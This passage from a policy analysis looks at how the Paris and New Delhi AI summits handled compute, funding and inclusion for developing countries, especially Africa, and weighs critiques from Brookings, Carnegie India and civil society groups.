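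Brazil's main research supercomputer, Santos Dumont, is also publicly owned. Public ownership gives a government more control, but the government then has to pay for repairs, electricity and new chips every few years. A regional centre spreads those costs among countries, provided the host keeps paying its share and its neighbours trust it with their work.

### What African governments asked for in Kigali

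African governments had begun their own AI planning before the Paris summit. In July 2024, ministers on the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy. It covers skills, data, infrastructure, regulation and investment from 2025 to 2030, and mainly sets out what member states should do at home. The African Union's own budget is small, so national governments and outside investors would have to pay for any data centres.

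African governments made their largest request in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda. In the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. The fund would be twenty times the size of the global fund that António Guterres later proposed in New Delhi, and larger than the amount Microsoft says it will invest in the Global South by 2030.

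The $60 billion is a target that the governments did not divide among contributors, so no particular contributor would be responsible if the money didn't come. Ten months after Kigali, Sharma and Munga still listed the fund among "emerging mechanisms" for pooling resources and reported no payments into it.

Sharma and Munga described the work of the Africa AI Council as emerging too. The council grew out of the same summit, through Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital technology, to coordinate AI policy and investment across the continent. It could be useful even without much money, for instance by negotiating on behalf of many small buyers to get better prices from cloud companies than a single university could. They suggested that the council work with the managers of India's pool to give African start-ups access to shared compute, which implies that no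 such arrangement existed when the New Delhi summit opened.

### Chips and grants on the continent

Private companies have moved faster than the fund. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data-centre company, is building a data centre filled with GPUs, which it calls an AI factory. Andrew Sweet of the Rockefeller Foundation recalled attending the launch in Kigali in April 2025. Gitau said that by February 2026 Cassava was talking about 2,000 GPUs.

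If they ran all the time, those chips would provide 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times Gitau's estimate of the continent's need, so in principle a single company could close the gap. But Cassava has to earn back what it spends on the chips, and the researchers Gitau has in mind are short of compute largely because they can't pay the market price. Once the GPUs are running, the cost of renting them will therefore be a bigger problem for Africa than a shortage of chips.

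Hardware can also sit unused after it is bought. Gitau, who used to work on digital projects at the African Development Bank, recalled returning to some of them after three years to find that nobody had ever switched on the computers the bank had bought. She expects the same to happen with GPUs in countries that lack reliable power, trained staff and data. Nigeria, with 110 million internet users, ranks first in her index of demand for compute but scores poorly on her measure of readiness to run a facility. On the same panel, Martin Tisné of Current AI warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand mostly unused. India's figures suggest that even a country with plenty of engineers faces this risk.

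She therefore advises governments to prepare people, datasets and practical uses first. She said Kenya doesn't need a gigawatt of compute and might manage with a 200-megawatt facility. That could still power something like 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of times the number needed to supply the GPU hours she estimated for the whole continent. Those hours would help researchers get started, but building a facility that large would mean counting on a commercial industry to use it.

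The LINGUA Africa language grants combine computing power with other support that developers need. Some winners receive cash and computing time, and others only computing time, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winning projects covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers. Makerere University in Uganda is recording speech about maternal and child health in five languages, and Arusha Technical College is building an open collection of Tanzanian Sign Language.

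Each grant is worth up to $250,000, so the whole round is worth at most $6.5 million. About one applicant in thirty succeeded. Of the 26 lead organisations, 21 are based in Africa, including five in Kenya, and the rest are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. The programme has no government partners. It is small, but unlike India's pool, it gives named African institutions free computing time.

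### What they obtained in Paris and New Delhi

In Paris, African governments mostly gained representation. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria became founding members of the organisation that grew into Current AI, and the African Union Commission signed the summit statement. None of this brought a quota of GPU hours or a contribution to the fund that African governments proposed in Kigali two months later.

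Kenya and Egypt had more influence over the New Delhi agenda because they helped lead the group that dealt with compute. Garg said that most of the countries the group consulted wanted "agency in AI" as well as access, meaning a say in how the systems work and whose languages and priorities they reflect. The group's Charter and the plan for MAITRI reflect that wish, but neither came with computing time.

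Gitau's request was easier to measure. She said she could now tell India how many GPU hours were needed and ask how many it could give. She had already asked the UN Development Programme in Italy, which told her it had 1.5 million hours to donate, enough to cover 60% of a year's need. This was still an offer when she described it, but it was larger and more specific than anything governments promised Africa in the texts they endorsed at either summit.

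## How Brookings, Carnegie and civil society writers judged the promises

Kenya and Egypt helped lead the New Delhi working group on compute, which gave them a say in what the summit discussed but not resources such as money, chips or trained staff. Most of the published criticism of the summits is about who gets a say. Critics and supporters often use "inclusion" to mean either a say or resources, so a complaint about who spoke on a panel can be mistaken for evidence about where money went.

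### Who was in the room

New Delhi drew far more people than any earlier summit. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, put recorded attendance at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which Brookings published three weeks earlier, gives 300,000. The higher figure may count people once for each day they attended. New Delhi was open to the public and the earlier summits were by invitation, so attendance is a poor guide to their relative influence.

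Alanoca and Okolo complain that the size of the crowd made it hard to see who was missing, though they rely mostly on other people's accounts. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, noted that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She welcomed the end of invitation-only summits, but said organisers had left civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of big technology companies came. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a far-off room in the last session of the last day.

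Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, who wrote *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), had more direct knowledge because they ran a side event in New Delhi for over 400 people. They report that organisers did not admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech. They also credit India with setting up expert groups, accrediting outside events and putting civil society sessions on the main programme. They call the result a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite these groups to speak but rarely let them shape the agenda or decisions.

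For the Geneva summit in 2027, Alanoca and Okolo want dates that suit more regions, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, and financial support for people who can't afford one of the world's most expensive cities. That support would only cover taking part in the summit, and it would not cost much. For the New Delhi summit, a project run by two non-profit and university groups supported travel for four dozen experts from developing countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

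### What the Internet Freedom Foundation counted

The only attempt to measure the imbalance came from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, credits the foundation with an analysis of the summit programme but gives no figures. Gupta (2026), the foundation's founding director, gives figures in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*. He doesn't say who did the counting, but the figures almost certainly come from the same analysis.

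It covers 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of them (roughly 317), and multinational companies and industry associations organised about 35% (278). If no event falls into both groups, about 200 remain for universities, charities, unions and other organisers. Company heads had their own round table, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had no equivalent.

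Gupta also offers a "rough keyword analysis". He finds that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" fill the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" are mostly absent from the titles of the high-level plenaries. He gives no word counts and no rule for classifying events with several organisers, so nobody could repeat the analysis exactly. The article came out the day before the summit opened, so it could describe only what was scheduled. A session with "scale" in its title might still have discussed discrimination.

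Government and business would still dominate even if the count were off by a good margin. But 200 events is a large number by the standards of this summit series, twice the number of people who attended Bletchley Park. Alanoca and Okolo cite the analysis through Sinha, so the finding in all three articles rests on one count. That count covers only organisers and titles, so it can't show whether any developing country received money or compute.

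Gupta has better evidence on whether hosts keep their promises. When India chaired the G20 group of large economies, the members adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) that included commitments on human rights and transparency. Around the same time, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency activists, weakens the right to information. This is only one case, but it gave Gupta a reason to expect little from a New Delhi declaration before he had seen one.

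### The argument over "sovereignty"

At the summit, the journalist Karen Hao warned that AI companies were taking control of words such as "regulation" and "sovereignty". Alanoca and Okolo develop the point, arguing that a government cannot audit a closed system on which it builds essential services, and that the supplier decides the price and the safeguards. They argue that sovereignty becomes a marketing opportunity if the supplier then advertises this arrangement as "sovereign AI".

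The earlier Brookings article is more relaxed about the same sales pitch. Its starting point is that most countries cannot hope to control everything from the chips to the models. It recommends "managed interdependence" instead, in which a government:

- lists the parts of its AI systems that depend on foreigners;
- picks the weaknesses it can afford to fix;
- spreads its purchases over several suppliers;
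- insists on common technical standards, so that it can switch between them.

On this view, the American offer in New Delhi has some merit. Washington plans to include partner countries' own AI firms in its export packages, send technical helpers through the Peace Corps, and finance exports through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank. The article treats this as a sign that the United States may adapt its technology to local needs. Part of its evidence is weak, since it rests on the writers' impression that many panellists agreed with a report the writers had just published.

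Both Brookings articles accept that poor countries will buy a lot of American technology, but they differ over how much bargaining power the buyers keep. A ministry has some control if it can move its data and software to another supplier; otherwise it will pay whatever its current supplier asks. Export finance is a real resource, but it usually comes as a loan or guarantee for buying goods from the lender's country.

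Sinha wanted India to use the summit to get middle-sized powers to pool resources and markets, so that they depended less on American and Chinese firms. Sinha thought the government instead reduced "democratisation" to better access to data and infrastructure for domestic companies. Sinha wrote this on the third day of the summit, before the Declaration came out, but the description fits India's GPU pool well, since the pool subsidises only users in India.

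### Verdicts on Paris, and a different objection

Sinha, who now heads European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had reached a similar view of France. After the Paris summit in 2025, Sinha wrote that its structure, focus and even name marked a deliberate move from safety and regulation towards innovation. A year later, Sinha called both summits trade events at which each host mainly wanted private investment in its own AI industry.

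*Reframing Impact*, a January 2026 essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is more favourable to one part of the Paris summit. It calls public-interest AI a theme with room for alternatives to what industry was building. But many civil society groups had warned that an open, public-interest ecosystem would fail unless governments also dealt with competition. The warning applies to Current AI, because a free public chatbot still has to run on servers whose owners may be its competitors. The institute also asked whether campaigners should engage with summits at all when they had more leverage in national politics and in local fights over data centres.

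Hickok and colleagues rate Paris as mixed on access because its steering committee and working groups included outsiders, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted. Paris did better than New Delhi on resources. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* credits Paris with the $400 million for Current AI and a 91-partner coalition on AI's environmental effects, and notes that New Delhi produced no new coalition of governments.

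Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) focuses on harm rather than access. Amnesty's research director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said that world leaders had praised India's technological progress while the summit glossed over the harm that AI systems do to marginalised people there. More compute would not fix that harm, and might worsen it if it went to the agencies using those systems.

### Carnegie India and the Global AI Impact Commons

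The most favourable assessment is Nidhi Singh's essay in the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues. She argues that India proved that the makers of the most advanced models need not define the global conversation, and that later hosts will find the change "difficult to walk back". Her evidence is a list of the week's results, including the endorsements, the Charter and the companies' promises, which supports a claim about who has a voice in that conversation. On resources, she writes that the summit "catalyzed" more than $200 billion of investment, but this credits the summit with spending that companies might have planned anyway.

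In the same collection, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh examine one outcome, the Global AI Impact Commons, an online library of AI projects that have already helped particular groups of people, such as farmers, students or patients. They see a need for it because developing countries share many problems, including overstretched clinics and fragile food supply chains, but seldom hear what has worked elsewhere. Many projects also succeed as trials but never grow.

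Each entry gives the project's results, the measures behind them, the partners involved, and the technology, money and staff that another country would need to copy it. The entry on Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, attributes its success to modest resource needs and a legal tradition that India shares with several African countries. It rates the tool as highly replicable in those countries, and African pilots are under way. A court official in a common-law country could learn roughly what the tool requires before spending anything, but would still have to find the money.

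Carnegie India was a "knowledge partner" to the working group behind the Commons and contributed to the Commons itself, according to a footnote. Mittal and Singh are still frank about its weaknesses. They suggest adding failures, because users can't learn what to avoid from successes alone. They also say that somebody must check new submissions and update old ones, or the library will become an unreliable archive. In April 2026 they wrote that the Commons still needed a permanent institution and stable funding to do this work. It is unclear whether anyone has provided them since.

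India has built this kind of thing before. Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, points to a library of digital public infrastructure that came out of India's G20 year, which the country's IT ministry maintains, and to a cybersecurity portal that India has promoted at the UN. Basu sees a diplomatic logic in them. A library lets India lead the developing world without taking sides between Washington, Beijing and Brussels. It also asks little of anyone, and Basu warns that listing a good project is no substitute for transferring the technology or paying to deploy it. (Basu quotes the Declaration's passage on the Trusted AI Commons, but the argument fits the Impact Commons better.)

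According to Telecom Live's *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, 'AI commons'*, Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, told a meeting in Delhi before the summit that India favoured a funding facility for shared AI resources as well as a library. He said this was on the summit's agenda. The outcomes in February included the library but not the funding facility.

### What the writers think would bring resources

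Charukeshi Bhatt's essay in the Carnegie India collection argues that when AI performs poorly in a language such as Yoruba, the trouble starts with who speaks, writes down and digitises the language. Developers usually blame a shortage of data, but Bhatt sees a dataset as the last product of a long process. Researchers in Africa found that digitised text, which came largely from laws and government documents, felt alien to native speakers. A model trained on it may answer a farmer fluently and still get the meaning wrong, and the farmer may have no way to check.

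Bhatt proposes local language centres where speakers, teachers and specialists record everyday usage, with long-term pay for people who label and check the data. She also wants the companies that build models to help sustain this work, but she doesn't estimate its cost. The AI companies' New Delhi promise to test their models covers only the last stage of this process.

Sharma and Munga published their proposals three days before the summit, so the proposals offer a standard for judging it. They begin with earlier cooperation among developing countries. Starting in the 1970s, Brazil shared farming methods from its savannah with African countries including Mozambique and Ghana. Yields rose in some regions, but in places the methods damaged soil and strained water supplies. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to rework them. A later Indian project linked African hospitals and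 universities to Indian ones over a network. It achieved moderate results despite delays and confusion over responsibilities.

They therefore make three recommendations. Governments should build on existing programmes instead of inventing new frameworks. They should set up lasting "practice spaces", where the officials and engineers who do the work can test things together in working groups with a deadline and a concrete product. And they should pool money, with each country contributing some of its own, since cooperation that relies on outside funding can deepen dependence.

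Their best example of the first two is LatAm-GPT, a language model for Latin America that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. More than thirty institutions have contributed to over eight terabytes of text. They keep ownership of their data and license it for agreed uses. Neither summit created the project. The New Delhi summit mostly produced new frameworks without funding, which Sharma and Munga had advised against, although MAITRI could still become a practice space.

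Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (June 2026) takes up several of these ideas and gives more detail on the size of the gap. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, and Africa and Latin America together hold 3% of the world's AI compute. In fifteen African countries, 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills. The article recommends joint infrastructure, shared datasets and technical working groups. It also suggests that countries with clean electricity, such as Brazil, whose grid is 88% renewable, should use it to attract data centres. It doesn't estimate what any of this would cost or say who should pay, and its figure of 18,000 GPUs for India's pool was out of date, at less than half the total by then.

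Research ICT Africa calls the Declaration's commitments "operationally thin" and finds little in them about how to close gaps in infrastructure, compute or capital. Some details in its critique are careless (its shares of signatories from the Global South and Global North add up to 110%), but the Declaration's text supports the main point.

The most far-reaching demands came in July 2026 from two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, which have 45 and 26 member organisations according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) addressed governments meeting in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It says the "many summits and conversations" on AI have failed to deal with the power of a few American and Chinese companies,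 which control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

Two of the demands in the full text of CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) concern resources. One borrows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations. Under this principle, all countries share a problem, but those that did most to cause it and can best afford to act should do more. For AI, this would mean that rich countries fund infrastructure and models that developing countries run themselves. The other demand is for a public "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. A central hub would coordinate research centres in many countries and give researchers from poorer ones access to compute. The coalitions don't say how much either proposal would cost or what share each country would pay,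 so governments could agree to both and still argue for years about funding.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila think resources are moving in the opposite direction. They see the New Delhi summit as part of a trend in which developing countries offer their land, resources and populations to help AI companies grow. Adarsh Ranjan gives this some support in the Carnegie India collection, noting that most of India's data centres are in its most water-stressed cities and that a developer can build one without a full environmental impact assessment. The investment is still worth having, but a fair account of its benefits would weigh them against the water it uses.

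### The case for the summits

India's supporters can answer part of this criticism well. The first summits barely discussed access for poorer countries, and a government can't fund a goal that nobody has proposed. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the Declaration gives the UN a set of priorities to develop. It also reports that the UN held a consultation on its Global Dialogue alongside the summit. This gave poorer countries more of a say, because many of their representatives were already in New Delhi and could take part.

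A summit also has no budget of its own, and leaders who meet for two days can't vote one, because that is a job for parliaments. It is unfair to fault a conference for not acting like a development bank. On openness, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said the government had deliberately given ordinary people access to leading thinkers on AI. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the minister also claimed a world record for involving 250,000 students. Letting the public in was a real change, though the record is a publicity stunt.

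Organisers in New Delhi kept civil society away from the leaders on the most important day, but given this evidence it would be unfair to say they shut it out altogether. The argument about treasuries is weak because hosts can choose to use a summit to raise money. France used its summit to gather commitments for Current AI, and India's own official had wanted a funding facility on the agenda.

Supporters of the summits also want money. The South Centre writes that better representation "must be backed by concrete commitments", and in July it asked the UN dialogue for financing and measurable progress (South Centre, 2026). Its brief puts the cost of building a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region at $5–6 million per megawatt at the lower end, and says Africa can be more expensive. At that price, the 200-megawatt facility that Shikoh Gitau thought might be enough for Kenya would cost at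 least $1 billion, a third of the global fund that Guterres proposed for all developing countries, and that probably doesn't include GPUs.

The defence does not answer the criticism by Hickok and colleagues about follow-up. The summits have no permanent secretariat and no system for tracking what governments and companies do afterwards. Each host starts afresh, and Switzerland's turn as host was confirmed only in New Delhi. A small staff could keep a public record of promises and payments without a new treaty, and the Swiss government could begin by asking every endorser of the Declaration what it has funded since February 2026.
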